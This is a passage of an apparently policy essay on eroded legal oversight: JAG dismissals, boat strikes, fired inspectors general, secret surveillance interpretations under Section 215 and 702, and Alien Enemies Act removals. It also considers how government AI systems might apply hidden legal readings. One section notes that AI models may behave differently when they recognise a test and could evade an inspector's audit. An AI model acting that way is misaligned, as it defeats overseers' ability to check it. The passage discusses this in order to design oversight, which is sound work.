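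The administration also lent judge advocates to civilian agencies, despite Hegseth's complaint about civilian work. Ioanes (2026), in *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*, reports that roughly 600 served as immigration judges or special prosecutors. Novelly (2026), in *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs in civilian roles*, mentions only "dozens". Republican lawmakers removed a proposed limit on the practice in early June, and two weeks later a measure to investigate it advanced in the Senate. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (2026) argues that such postings harm readiness. Even without dismissals, they also leave fewer lawyers to advise commanders.

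### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 American forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean that the administration said was carrying drugs, and killed 11 people. It was the first in a series of strikes that had killed more than 100 people by the end of the year. Smuggling is a crime, and police may not normally kill suspects who pose no immediate threat. The strikes could be lawful only if the law of war applied, which would require an armed conflict between the United States and the drug cartels, and many outside experts thought no such conflict existed.

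The most detailed report of an internal objection came from NBC News in November 2025. Citing unnamed sources, NBC reported that the senior judge advocate at Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for the region, had warned in August that the strikes might be unlawful killings, and that more senior officials, including lawyers at OLC, had overruled him. The Pentagon denied the report and said no department lawyer who knew of the operations had raised such concerns with the lawyers above them. The Independent, relying on CNN, reported more generally that Hegseth was cutting judge advocates out of decisions.

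These accounts rest on people who would not give their names, so the details of the objection remain uncertain. The existence of the other legal opinion is much firmer. Officials acknowledged that OLC had written a classified one, and the administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with the cartels. The *Washington Post* reported that the opinion also concluded that troops who took part should not face prosecution. (A separate argument, over whether the strikes were "hostilities" that needed Congress's approval, belongs with Congress's own powers.)

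If NBC's account is right, the command's lawyer could still give independent advice, as the statute requires, and the strikes began a few weeks later anyway. His superiors would have had no need to silence him once they had an opinion from OLC. The service lawyers had lost to OLC in the same way in 2003, when the top posts were filled and nobody had been dismissed. So the dismissals cannot fully explain what happened in 2025.

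The removals may still have mattered lower in the ranks. Lepper worried that they gave commanders a reason to stop listening to their lawyers. A colonel might also hesitate to put doubts in writing after seeing two generals lose their jobs, although no study has measured such an effect. *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law* (Maurer, 2025) argues that institutional obstacles would keep military lawyers in tactical units from stopping misuse of the armed forces, whoever led the corps.

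### A legal reading built into a targeting system

A judge advocate in an operations centre usually considers one proposed strike at a time. If she thinks the people on a particular boat are not fighters, she can say so before the strike, and a lawyer on another shift can reach the same view about the next one. Even under a binding OLC opinion, a person has a chance before each strike to notice that the facts don't fit the opinion.

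Suppose engineers build a targeting system that sorts boats into military objectives and civilian vessels. Someone gives them a definition of a military objective that includes any boat working for a listed cartel. The system then applies that definition to every boat its sensors detect. A lawyer who reviews its proposals may check only whether each boat meets the definition and never consider whether the definition is right.

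This could also work in favour of restraint. If a careful lawyer wrote the definition, a tired or frightened officer would get the same answer as a rested one. Investigators could read the definition afterwards, which they cannot do with a colonel's instincts. A single update would correct a mistake everywhere, though an update could also widen the definition everywhere.

Legal review is supposed to catch a bad definition before anyone uses the system. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare. The United States has not joined the treaty, but the Pentagon's own rules require similar reviews, and each service's judge advocates carry out many of them. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required legal review both before development and before fielding.

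*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) argues that lawyers need to be involved much earlier and for much longer. A lawyer who first sees a finished system may find that changing the definition of a target means rebuilding much of it. The paper divides a system's life into planning, design, development and deployment. In planning, the military should identify the legal duties that the system must respect. Designers should then make its reasoning open to inspection, and developers should test it for legal compliance as well as accuracy. Once the system is in use, operators need legal training and the authority to reject its suggestions.

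A single approval can also go out of date. Machine learning systems may change after deployment, and people find new uses for old software. Assaad and Dorsey give the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon system that began by analysing video before operators adapted it for targeting. They also think Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli military has used to generate targets in Gaza, could in principle have passed a formal Article 36 review. The danger came largely from how quickly people acted on the systems' long lists of targets, and a review of the software alone could easily miss that.

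Somebody can overrule the judge advocate at every stage. A commander can reject her advice on a strike, at some legal risk to himself. If she objects to a system during its development, the Pentagon's general counsel, OLC or the president can issue a contrary opinion without persuading her. The way the military has set up the system determines whether any judge advocate learns that a law-following AI has switched to the new interpretation.

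An AI system could learn the mistake Pede saw in officers, which was to treat every cautious policy as a legal limit. One natural way to train a system to recognize lawful strikes is to use past decisions, and many of those come from counterterrorism campaigns whose rules were stricter than the law. The system could also learn the opposite mistake from records of the boat strikes. Someone would have to mark in the old files which refusals rested on law, which rested on policy, and which approvals a competent lawyer had disputed. Judge advocates are the obvious people to do this, if enough of them still work for the military and their superiors let them mark an official opinion as wrong.

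## The dismissal of the inspectors general

Judge advocates advise commanders before an operation, whereas inspectors general mostly investigate what an agency has already done and report to its head and to Congress. Four weeks before Hegseth announced that he was replacing the military's top lawyers, President Trump dismissed nearly all the inspectors general of the cabinet departments.

### The emails of 24 January 2025

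The White House personnel office sent the dismissals on a Friday night in identical two-sentence emails, which cited "changing priorities" and took effect immediately. Most accounts, including The Independent's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* (2025), put the number of dismissals at 17. Grassley and Durbin (2025), the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, counted 18 offices, based on an NBC report. Cornett (2025) reports in *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump* that Justice and Homeland Security were the only cabinet departments to keep their inspectors general.

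The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) explains that a president may remove an inspector general but, since 2008, has had to notify both chambers of Congress in writing 30 days beforehand. Since 2022 the notice must also contain a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". Law & Crime reported that Congress added that requirement after Trump dismissed inspectors general in his first term while citing little more than a loss of confidence. In January 2025 he dismissed inspectors general without giving Congress notice. Grassley and Durbin asked him for his reasons four days later, and by September he had not replied.

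Trump called the dismissals "a very common thing to do". The nearest precedent is from 1981, when Ronald Reagan removed all 15 inspectors general on his first day in office. Congress did not yet require advance notice, and Reagan later renominated five of them. L. H. Fountain, the House chairman who oversaw the matter, thought the worst damage was the impression that inspectors general should expect to leave with each administration. From then until 2025, new presidents kept the inspectors general they inherited.

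### A violation without a remedy

Eight of the dismissed officials sued. On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had violated the Inspector General Act, according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. She still refused to reinstate them. In her view, they had not shown the irreparable harm needed for an injunction, because Trump could send Congress the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

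Reyes left open whether the inspectors general could get other remedies, such as back pay, and paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. On 20 July 2026, she told both sides to prepare for a conference in late August on their requests for a final judgment. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Storch v. Hegseth* shows no appeal as of 22 July.

The administration's best argument is that the notice rule is unconstitutional. Goldsmith (2025) made that case in *Trump Fired 17 Inspectors General*, within three days of the dismissals. He reads the rule as a weak version of a law that allows dismissal only for good cause, since the president must give some reason and wait a month. Goldsmith thinks inspectors general are probably inferior officers but do too much to fit the narrow exception to the president's removal power for such officers, since they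 serve indefinitely, can open investigations across a whole department, and set policy for those investigations. Soskin (2025), a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, also argued in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* that the exceptions to the removal power did not apply.

The opposing argument is that the rule leaves the decision entirely with the president, who can dismiss any inspector general for any reason he is willing to write down. Butash's *How to Legally—and Illegally—Fire Inspectors General* quotes a congressional report that describes the notice period as a chance for "dialogue" when a removal looks political. The period also gives an office time to hand over its investigations. Goldsmith himself pointed out in *Maximum Executive Power and the Fate of the Unitary Executive* (Executive Functions) that Trump could easily have complied with the rule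 and got the same result.

*Slaughter* has since strengthened Goldsmith's side, although it did not settle the position of inferior officers. Another district judge has held that Congress may regulate the removal of inferior officers, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*. That case concerned a prosecutor whom the president had not appointed, so it helps the inspectors general only a little.

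The dismissals took practical effect when agency heads cut off the officials' access to networks, devices and buildings. If an AI agent had managed that access, it would have had to decide whether a dismissal without notice was valid. The text of the statute suggested it was not, but the president's view of the Constitution implied that it was. An agent built to wait for a court would have waited eight months for a ruling that the president had broken the law, and the court did not order anyone's access restored.

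### Replacements and money

Goldsmith considers the 2022 limits on temporary replacements more important than the notice rule, and more likely to survive in court. Under these limits, a senior official in the inspector general's own office normally takes over. The president can substitute only another Senate-confirmed inspector general or a senior employee from an inspector general's office. Permanent successors need the Senate's approval. By late September 2025, the Senate had confirmed one of Trump's nominees for the eight plaintiffs' posts. Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* objects that some of Trump's choices were openly partisan or had ties to the agency heads they would investigate.

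In autumn 2025 the White House budget office also withheld money from the council that coordinates the inspectors general and runs their shared training and websites. A budget office spokesman accused inspectors general of becoming corrupt and partisan. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a think tank critical of the administration, called the decision illegal and reported that it had shut down portals whistleblowers used to submit complaints. The budget office later released some of the money after Republican senators objected. The think tank also counted 28 inspector general offices without a Senate-confirmed leader that November.

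### What an inspector general can do

Inspectors general have a legal right to their agencies' records. Just Security notes that their staff can take files from an agency's cloud systems without asking officials to send them. They can also interview employees and subpoena documents from contractors. Many offices have investigators who carry firearms, execute search warrants and make arrests. Each inspector general reports to Congress twice a year. If one reports an especially serious problem to the agency head, the head must send the report to Congress within seven days.

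Most agency heads cannot stop an inspector general's investigation, but the defense secretary can stop some. The Inspector General Act lets him halt an audit, investigation or subpoena that requires information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal inquiries, or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. He can do this only if he decides it is necessary to protect national security interests. An investigation of an AI that directs troop movements would almost certainly require information about operational plans. If the secretary halts the work, the inspector general has 30 days to tell Congress, and the secretary then has another 30 to explain his decision. Congress would therefore learn that he had used the power, though possibly not until the operation was over.

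An inspector general also cannot order an agency to do anything. She can report that a programme is illegal, but the agency can continue it if its lawyers disagree. Those lawyers may also decide which records she sees. The act provides for access to "all records", but in 2015 OLC concluded that other statutes allowed the Justice Department to withhold some wiretap, grand jury and credit information from its own inspector general. Congress passed a law in 2016 to reverse that reading.

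### The Ukraine complaint

The clearest conflict between an inspector general and OLC began on 12 August 2019, when an intelligence official sent a complaint to Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, about a phone call between Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The official had not heard the call but had learned from colleagues that Trump had pressed Zelensky to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election.

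By law, Atkinson had 14 days to decide whether a complaint about an "urgent concern" appeared credible. If it did, the director of national intelligence had seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Atkinson found the complaint credible and urgent, and on 26 August he passed it to the acting director, Joseph Maguire.

Maguire's office asked OLC whether he had to forward the complaint to Congress. The statute defined an urgent concern as, among other things, a serious abuse or violation of law relating to "an intelligence activity" within the director's responsibility. Atkinson reasoned that the director was responsible for helping to protect elections from foreign interference, so a president's request for such interference was covered. On 3 September OLC replied that a president's diplomatic call was not an intelligence activity and that the complaint accused nobody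 in the intelligence agencies. It concluded that Maguire had no duty to forward the complaint and that it belonged with the Justice Department. The department's Criminal Division later found no campaign finance violation.

Both readings are plausible. OLC's reading follows the wording of the definition more closely, while Atkinson's better fits the law's purpose of getting serious allegations to Congress. Maguire followed OLC because its opinions bind the executive branch. Atkinson still disagreed with OLC but accepted that he was bound too.

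On 9 September Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed but did not describe its contents. Adam Schiff, who chaired the House committee, subpoenaed Maguire four days later and made the dispute public. Reporters soon established that the complaint concerned Trump and Ukraine. On 24 September the Speaker of the House announced an impeachment inquiry, and the Senate unanimously called for the complaint's release. The administration gave it to Congress the next day, and the House committee published a declassified version on 26 September.

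No court ruled on what "urgent concern" meant. Almost 70 inspectors general asked OLC to withdraw or change its opinion, arguing that it would discourage whistleblowers, but OLC refused. The House impeached Trump, the Senate acquitted him, and in April 2020 he told Congress that he was removing Atkinson.

In 2022 Congress broadened the definition and gave the inspector general the authority to decide whether a complaint meets it. This is a rare case in which an inspector general's reading of a statute is supposed to be final. A determined president may still be able to override that reading, because Executive Order 14215 makes the president's legal opinions binding on all executive branch employees, with no exception for inspectors general.

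### Testing an AI for a hidden reading

Atkinson lost the legal argument, but the complaint came out because he could tell Congress that someone was withholding it. An inspector general could similarly alert Congress if a government AI were applying a secret interpretation of the law.

An investigator could test how the AI that directs troop movements interprets the law when it is ordered to send soldiers to polling places. She would need a copy of the system, its instructions, its list of laws and its logs. She could then give it the same order many times and change only the supposed threat, from a foreign army to a drug cartel to protesters with rifles. If it sends soldiers against the army and the cartel but refuses to send them against the protesters, she knows that it treats a cartel as an "armed enemy", even if the legal opinion containing that interpretation is classified. The method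 would also work if nobody had written the interpretation down and the AI had picked it up in training.

The inspector general could report to Congress on how the AI interprets the statute, but she could not make the AI's operators adopt a different interpretation. If OLC had approved the current interpretation, the executive branch would treat the question as settled. Congress could still change the statute or refuse to pay for the system.

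A test like this can miss things. The agency might give the investigator a different version from the one in use, and some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. An AI might also apply its unusual reading only in circumstances she did not think to try. Her right to run the test is also uncertain. The act covers records, documents and "other materials", and an agency could argue that these words don't entitle her to experiment on a model, especially one on a contractor's computers. Inside the executive branch, OLC would probably settle that dispute, as it did the one about wiretap records.

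An inspector general also has to know where to look. Atkinson learned about the call because officials talked to one another and one of them complained, which a government AI built to keep secrets would not do. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could design such systems to alert Congress automatically in suitable cases, or whether AI could give human whistleblowers an untraceable way to reach inspectors general. The first idea would again leave a difficult legal judgment to the AI, which would have to recognise a possible violation before it could report one.

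### Staff and access for AI audits

In May 2026 O'Keefe and colleagues still listed as an open question whether inspectors general are well equipped to oversee the executive branch's use of AI, and what extra powers or skills they would need. The available evidence is indirect. Some offices are large. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump fires HHS Inspector General* reports that the health department's has more than 1,600 auditors, evaluators, investigators, lawyers and managers. Such staff are well suited to tracing a fraudulent payment, but testing how a model interprets a statute also takes engineers, and the act's criteria for choosing an inspector general emphasise fields such as accounting, auditing and financial analysis.

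The Homeland Security inspector general examined the department's use of AI in a January 2025 report, but focused mainly on governance, such as whether the department had adequate guidance and an accurate list of its AI systems. An accurate list is a necessary start, because an inspector general can't test a system without knowing it exists.

Lack of access may hinder inspectors general more than lack of staff. In 2025 René Rocque, the Education Department's acting inspector general, told Congress that officials had met her office's requests for documents, information and interviews with "unreasonable denials and repeated delays". Less than two weeks later, in June, Trump replaced her. The timing suggests retaliation but does not prove it, because his letter to Congress gave another reason, that new leadership would better reflect his administration's "changed priorities". A department that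 withholds ordinary documents is unlikely to volunteer the instructions of an AI system that its leaders want to protect.

Just Security proposes moving the inspectors general into the legislative branch, where the president could not dismiss them as easily. They might then lose their direct access to agency computers, which an AI audit would depend on most. They might also have to stop using search warrants and making arrests, because under *Bowsher* officers whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive powers. A more modest option would leave them in the executive branch and have Congress refuse to fund any AI system unless the contract gave the inspector general a working copy to test, together with its instructions and logs. The defense secretary could still use his existing power to stop a test of a military system, but he would have to explain that decision to Congress.

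## Secret readings of surveillance law

The US government has already based a large programme on the kind of hidden legal interpretation that an inspector general might look for in an AI. From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a statute about records "relevant to an authorized investigation". Anyone could read the statute, but the government classified the interpretation that made it cover nearly every call. Critics call this kind of interpretation secret law. The public can debate the rules for wiretaps without knowing whose phones are tapped, but not without knowing how the government interprets those rules.

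### The memos of 2001 and 2004

The phone programme began weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when President George W. Bush, on his authority alone, allowed the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails without warrants and to collect metadata in bulk. Metadata shows who contacted whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 required court orders for much of this surveillance. John Yoo, a lawyer at OLC, wrote secret opinions concluding that the president's constitutional powers overrode the act. Until he left in 2003, he was the only OLC lawyer cleared for the programme, so no colleague could check his work. The White House did not let the NSA's own lawyers read the opinions either.

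Goldsmith took over OLC that October. He and a colleague found that Yoo had described parts of the programme wrongly and ignored provisions of FISA that counted against his conclusions. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify that the programme was lawful. The White House renewed it with the White House counsel's signature in place of the attorney general's. Bush stopped the bulk collection of internet metadata only after Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign, but the collection of phone records continued. In May Goldsmith issued a new opinion that upheld much of the remaining programme, relying mainly on Congress's 2001 vote to authorise force against those behind the attacks.

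Even the internet collection soon resumed, with a judge's approval. Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), made up of sitting federal judges, to approve surveillance of individual suspects after hearing from the government alone. In July 2004 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly granted the court's first request for bulk collection. She accepted that all the internet metadata was relevant to terrorism investigations, although only a very small share directly concerned terrorists, because analysts needed the whole collection to find that share. The most detailed official account of what followed is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes.

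### How "relevant" came to cover almost every call

In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed the warrantless interceptions. The phone companies, which were also handing over call records, became nervous, and *USA Today* reporters were already investigating those records. The government therefore sought a court order to compel the companies to cooperate, using Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI ask the FISC for "any tangible things" needed in a terrorism investigation.

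Congress had just tightened that section, requiring the FBI from March 2006 to show reasonable grounds to believe that the things it wanted were relevant to an authorised investigation. Two months later, government lawyers told the FISC that call records in bulk met the new test. They argued that terrorists' calls are hidden among billions of others, and that an analyst can find them by tracing a suspect's contacts only if the NSA already holds the full set of records. Collecting the full set was therefore necessary, they reasoned, so every record in it was relevant.

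On 24 May 2006 Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application in a ten-page order that mostly set rules for handling the data and didn't explain why the statute allowed the government to collect it. FISC judges renewed the order about every 90 days. None of them wrote an opinion explaining this reading of the statute until Claire Eagan did in August 2013, more than seven years later.

The board called the reasoning circular because once the government builds a tool that works by searching everything, everything becomes relevant, and only the tool's capacity limits the statute. Courts let investigators take large sets of documents, but in the cases the government cited there was always some factual reason to want that particular set, such as a fraud suspect's own files. The statute also referred to the FBI, but the companies sent their records to the NSA. A separate privacy law barred phone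 companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, which did not include Section 215 orders. The government's 2006 application did not mention that law. No opposing lawyer was present to raise it, and the government did not raise it with the court until late 2008.

An ordinary reader of Section 215 would have expected the FBI to use it for requests such as asking for a hotel register. In 2005 a Justice Department official supported that expectation by telling a House subcommittee that judges had granted 35 orders, for items such as driver's licence and apartment leasing records. That was a fair account at the time, but after May 2006 the number of orders was a very poor guide to how many people they covered, because a single order could cover millions.

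Congress extended the section in 2010 and again in 2011, and the government later argued that these extensions endorsed the reading. The intelligence and judiciary committees had received the 2006 application and order. Other members could at most read a five-page briefing paper that described the programme but contained no legal analysis. They had to read it in a secure room and could not copy it or take their notes away, and their personal staff could not get the clearance to help them. In 2011 the House intelligence committee did not offer the paper to the full House. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act but could not legally disclose it, warned that year that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out.

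### Three steps from a suspect

The FISC limited what the NSA could do with the records. Before an analyst searched for a phone number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then see the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. Each step was called a "hop".

The board calculated how many phone numbers' records an analyst could reach from one suspect if every number had 75 new contacts. The first hop would reach 75 numbers, the second 5,625 (75 × 75), and the third 421,875. The true figure would be lower because people who know each other tend to know the same people, but the board didn't estimate by how much.

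Analysts used fewer than 300 starting numbers in 2012, but on the same assumptions, 300 searches would reach over 120 million numbers. Starting late that year, the FISC also let the NSA run the searches automatically and keep the results in a database called the "corporate store". Analysts could search it for any valid foreign intelligence purpose without suspecting the person they looked up, so the main protection applied only to the starting number. In January 2014, shortly before the board reported, President Barack Obama cut the limit to two hops, which reduces the reach of one search to about 5,700 numbers.

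For more than two years the court did not know how the NSA was interpreting its orders. The orders restricted access to "archived" data, but each day the NSA automatically compared incoming call records with an alert list of nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had passed the suspicion test. When this came out in 2009, the NSA explained that it had thought the restriction did not apply to records still on their way into its databases. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this "strains credulity". The NSA's director said nobody at the agency had a complete technical understanding of the system, and engineers had built the alert list before the court's rules existed. Both explanations could be true, since software built for one set of rules can easily keep running under another. For about six months, Walton made the NSA seek the court's approval for each number it searched, but he let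 the collection continue because the government insisted it was vital.

### The programme's results

After the leaks of 2013, intelligence agencies listed 54 cases in which their two main surveillance programmes had contributed to a counterterrorism success. Twelve involved the phone records programme. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board studied those twelve with access to classified material and found none in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. In one case the programme arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, though the FBI might have found him anyway. He had sent money to a foreign terrorist group but was not planning an attack. In the other cases, the records mostly repeated what the FBI had learned by other means, or showed that a foreign suspect had no American contacts.

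The agencies had picked these cases themselves, so the cases were presumably among the best available. The board accepted that the programme was faster than subpoenas and reached further back in time, and its finding doesn't prove that the programme could never have helped. Rachel Brand, one of two members who dissented from the recommendation to end the programme, thought her colleagues gave too little weight to the need for a proactive approach. But the legal reading also depended on the claim that bulk collection was necessary, and the FISC had largely taken officials' word for that.

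### Exposure and the ruling of 2015

On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* published the first article based on documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The leak made lawsuits easier, because people who challenge secret surveillance usually can't prove that it affected them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper*, two district judges reached opposite conclusions about the surveillance programme 11 days apart that December. The judge in New York upheld it.

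The Second Circuit (2015), a federal appeals court, reversed him on 7 May 2015 and held that Section 215 did not authorise the bulk collection of phone records. Steptoe's *Second Circuit Declares NSA's Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful* quotes the judges' objection that the government was calling records relevant because they might help the NSA "at some unknown time in the future". It had taken nine years for an appeals court that had heard both sides to reject the government's reading.

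Less than a month later, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under Section 215 but allowed 180 days for the transition. The ACLU, which had brought the New York case, reports that the FISC then let the NSA restart the programme for that period. Judge Michael Mosman wrote that the Second Circuit's rulings did not bind the FISC and that he disagreed with its ruling in the ACLU's case. The NSA followed the FISC, but a law-following AI in its place would have needed to be told which court to obey, and the statute did not specify this. The Second Circuit later wrote that Congress had "endorsed our understanding" of relevance, according to emptywheel's *The Second Circuit Attempts to Reassert Its Non-Definition of Relevant* (2015).

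### Outside advocates and published opinions

The act also tried to prevent another secret reading of the law. The FISC must keep a list of at least five outside lawyers with security clearances and appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds that inappropriate. Former FISC judges had told the board that they did not need a lawyer arguing against the government on individual warrants but would have liked one when the government proposed a new programme. The government must also review significant FISC opinions for release and publish as much of them as it can.

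Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from disputes over Section 702 of FISA, which Congress passed in 2008 and which replaced Bush's warrantless interception programme with a legal version. The NSA may collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and the FISC approves the procedures each year. In the process, the agencies also collect the messages of Americans who write to those foreigners, and can search for them afterwards.

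In 2018 outside lawyers argued that the FBI was wrongly failing to keep separate records of its searches for Americans. Judge James Boasberg agreed, and the next year the FISC's appeals court upheld him on that point. The public did not see either decision until October 2019. The outside lawyers can't appeal when they lose, and a judge decides whether they take part at all. The duty to publish covers only court decisions, so an OLC opinion like Yoo's or the classified one on the boat strikes can stay secret indefinitely.

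Macon (2026) reports in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* that a FISC ruling of 17 March 2026 was still secret in mid-November, two months after the legal deadline for declassifying it. Macon writes for a site that campaigns against surveillance and gives few details. The ruling appears to be the one discussed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary that draws on press reports. According to that account, the court criticised agencies for using filters to pick out Americans' messages from broader results without logging this as a "query". The FBI's director, Kash Patel, had told Congress that more than 99 per cent of the bureau's queries followed the rules, a figure that would exclude filtered searches if they are not counted as queries.

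### Which companies must help with Section 702

Another secret dispute was over who must assist the NSA. Section 702 lets the government compel help from an "electronic communication service provider". In 2022 an unnamed company argued that it was not such a provider. The FISC agreed, as did its appeals court the following year. In this case, the government faced an opposing party with its own interests and lawyers.

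The government then asked Congress for a wider definition and got it in April 2024, in a law that also extended Section 702 for two years. The new definition covers almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Critics feared that it could reach landlords and cleaning contractors. The *New York Times* reported that the intended target was data centres. The Justice Department promised to use the new power only on the type of company involved in the court case, but that type remained classified. The Senate intelligence committee later approved narrower wording, but Congress left it out of the final bill.

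This reverses the problem with Section 215, because the public text is now broader than the government's stated practice. An AI that relied only on the text might send demands to companies the department had promised to leave alone. To keep the promise, it would need the classified description, and a later attorney general could change that description without telling the public.

### The renewal fight of 2026

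Section 702 came up for renewal again in April 2026. According to *Keep Pushing*, which Guariglia (2026) wrote for a digital rights group, members of both parties insisted that the FBI be required to get a warrant before looking at Americans' messages, and Congress passed a ten-day extension. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal that would have had FBI lawyers, instead of supervisors, approve those searches. The Senate declined to take up the bill on 5 June by a vote of 47 to 52, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, and the section lapsed a week later.

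The surveillance continued because the FISC's existing orders run until March 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, though he worried that companies might stop complying. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that Clayton, the attorney general and the CIA director have urged Congress to renew the section before Democrats take control in January, when a warrant rule becomes more likely. If the March ruling is still secret when Congress votes, most voters will again know less than the government about what their representatives are renewing.

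The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has been poorly placed to fill that gap. It had no members from early 2008 until August 2012, and its first full-time chairman took office a week before the Snowden stories began. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving one member, too few to open new investigations. Two of them sued, and Judge Walton, who had dealt with the alert list, ruled for them in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended his order. *Trump v. Slaughter* has since made such claims harder to win, and Congress never wrote an explicit protection against dismissal into the board's statute.

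### The case for secrecy

Officials have a serious argument for keeping a reading like the one from 2006 secret. If Americans had known that "relevant" covered all call records, terrorists would have known it too, and could have stopped using phones. Judges and members of the intelligence committees would check the reading on everyone's behalf, in place of public debate. Brand wrote in her dissent that she did not believe a programme or its legal justification "must necessarily be known to the public to be legitimate or lawful".

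The board's majority replied that the government can publish what it thinks a statute permits and still hide its targets and methods. The government's release of Eagan's opinion within a month, with few redactions, supports them, but it came after the leak. In 2006, publishing the reading would have come close to announcing the programme, because there was little other reason to read the statute so broadly. The majority accepted that consequence for ongoing programmes that affect Americans, but said a reading tied to one secret technique in one case could stay secret.

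The case against secrecy was stronger. Publishing a reading reveals more the further it departs from the statute's ordinary meaning, so the argument for secrecy is strongest for the readings that most need public scrutiny. Court and congressional oversight were also poor substitutes for that scrutiny, because the FISC approved the programme without explaining why and most members of Congress never saw the legal argument.

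### A classified reading inside an AI system

Suppose Congress lets a government AI search private records only when they are "relevant to an authorized investigation". The agency publishes this rule, but it also gives the system a classified memo that defines "relevant" as government lawyers did in 2006. The AI then searches almost everything, and the public documents about it give no reason to suspect this.

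Section 215 is a close precedent for such a system. The board found no bad faith among the officials who ran the phone programme. Most of them thought they were obeying the law, and the reading still lasted seven years. But people also ended the secrecy. Nervous phone companies helped push the government to go to court in 2006, and a contractor took the documents to reporters in 2013. An AI agent faces no liability, and an agency that uses one needs fewer analysts who might object or leak, so a hidden reading could last longer.

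The 2006 argument would also treat records as relevant whenever a tool needs all of them to find a few, so each better model would make more records relevant without a vote in Congress. More than two dozen groups that oppose a rushed renewal of Section 702 warn that AI already makes it cheaper to analyse Americans' data at scale, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*. Agencies can also buy much of that data from brokers. The Second Circuit rejected the 2006 argument for one statute, but a government lawyer could still apply it to another in a classified memo, and nobody outside the government would know to sue.

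Software can also hold people to a narrow reading of the law. The NSA's search tool was designed to stop analysts from searching beyond the third hop. An AI could also log which interpretation it applied to each search. A log like that might have exposed the alert list much sooner, though it would help only if someone with a reason to disagree with the interpretation could read it.

The government's argument for secrecy is stronger for AI in one way, because a person who knows exactly what makes a system flag someone can avoid doing it. That is a good reason to hide detection methods and thresholds, but it doesn't justify hiding which people or kinds of records the system may search. Congress could require agencies to publish any legal interpretation that changes who or what may be searched. If it allowed exceptions, it could bar AI systems from applying a secret interpretation until an outside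 advocate had contested it in the FISC, with a right of appeal.

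## Courts and the Alien Enemies Act removals

The judges who approved the phone records programme heard only from the government, in secret. Ordinary federal courts hear both sides in public, and their judges usually give reasons. The losing side must obey unless a higher court intervenes, and the president can't dismiss a judge who rules against him. But a judge can only stop an action before it is complete. On 15 March 2025 the Trump administration flew more than 130 Venezuelans towards a prison in El Salvador while a judge was still deciding whether to allow it.

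### A wartime statute and a prison gang

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets a president detain and remove citizens of a hostile country without the usual immigration process. It applies during a declared war with a foreign nation or government, or when one has carried out, attempted or threatened an "invasion or predatory incursion" against American territory. Earlier presidents used it only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars, according to The Independent's *Would President Donald Trump deport The Beatles?* (2026).

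On 14 March 2025 Trump signed a proclamation declaring that Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in a Venezuelan prison, was invading the United States, partly at the direction of Venezuela's government. He cited drug trafficking, illegal migration and "irregular warfare". The proclamation allowed officials to immediately remove any Venezuelan member aged 14 or over who was not a US citizen or permanent resident.

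Trump therefore decided both what "invasion" means and whether the facts amounted to one, and his officials decided who belonged to the gang. The law professor Steve Vladeck writes in *The End of the Alien Enemies Act Litigation?* that the administration's own intelligence agencies had rejected the factual basis for the proclamation. The five men who first sued all denied being members of the gang.

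### Saturday 15 March, hour by hour

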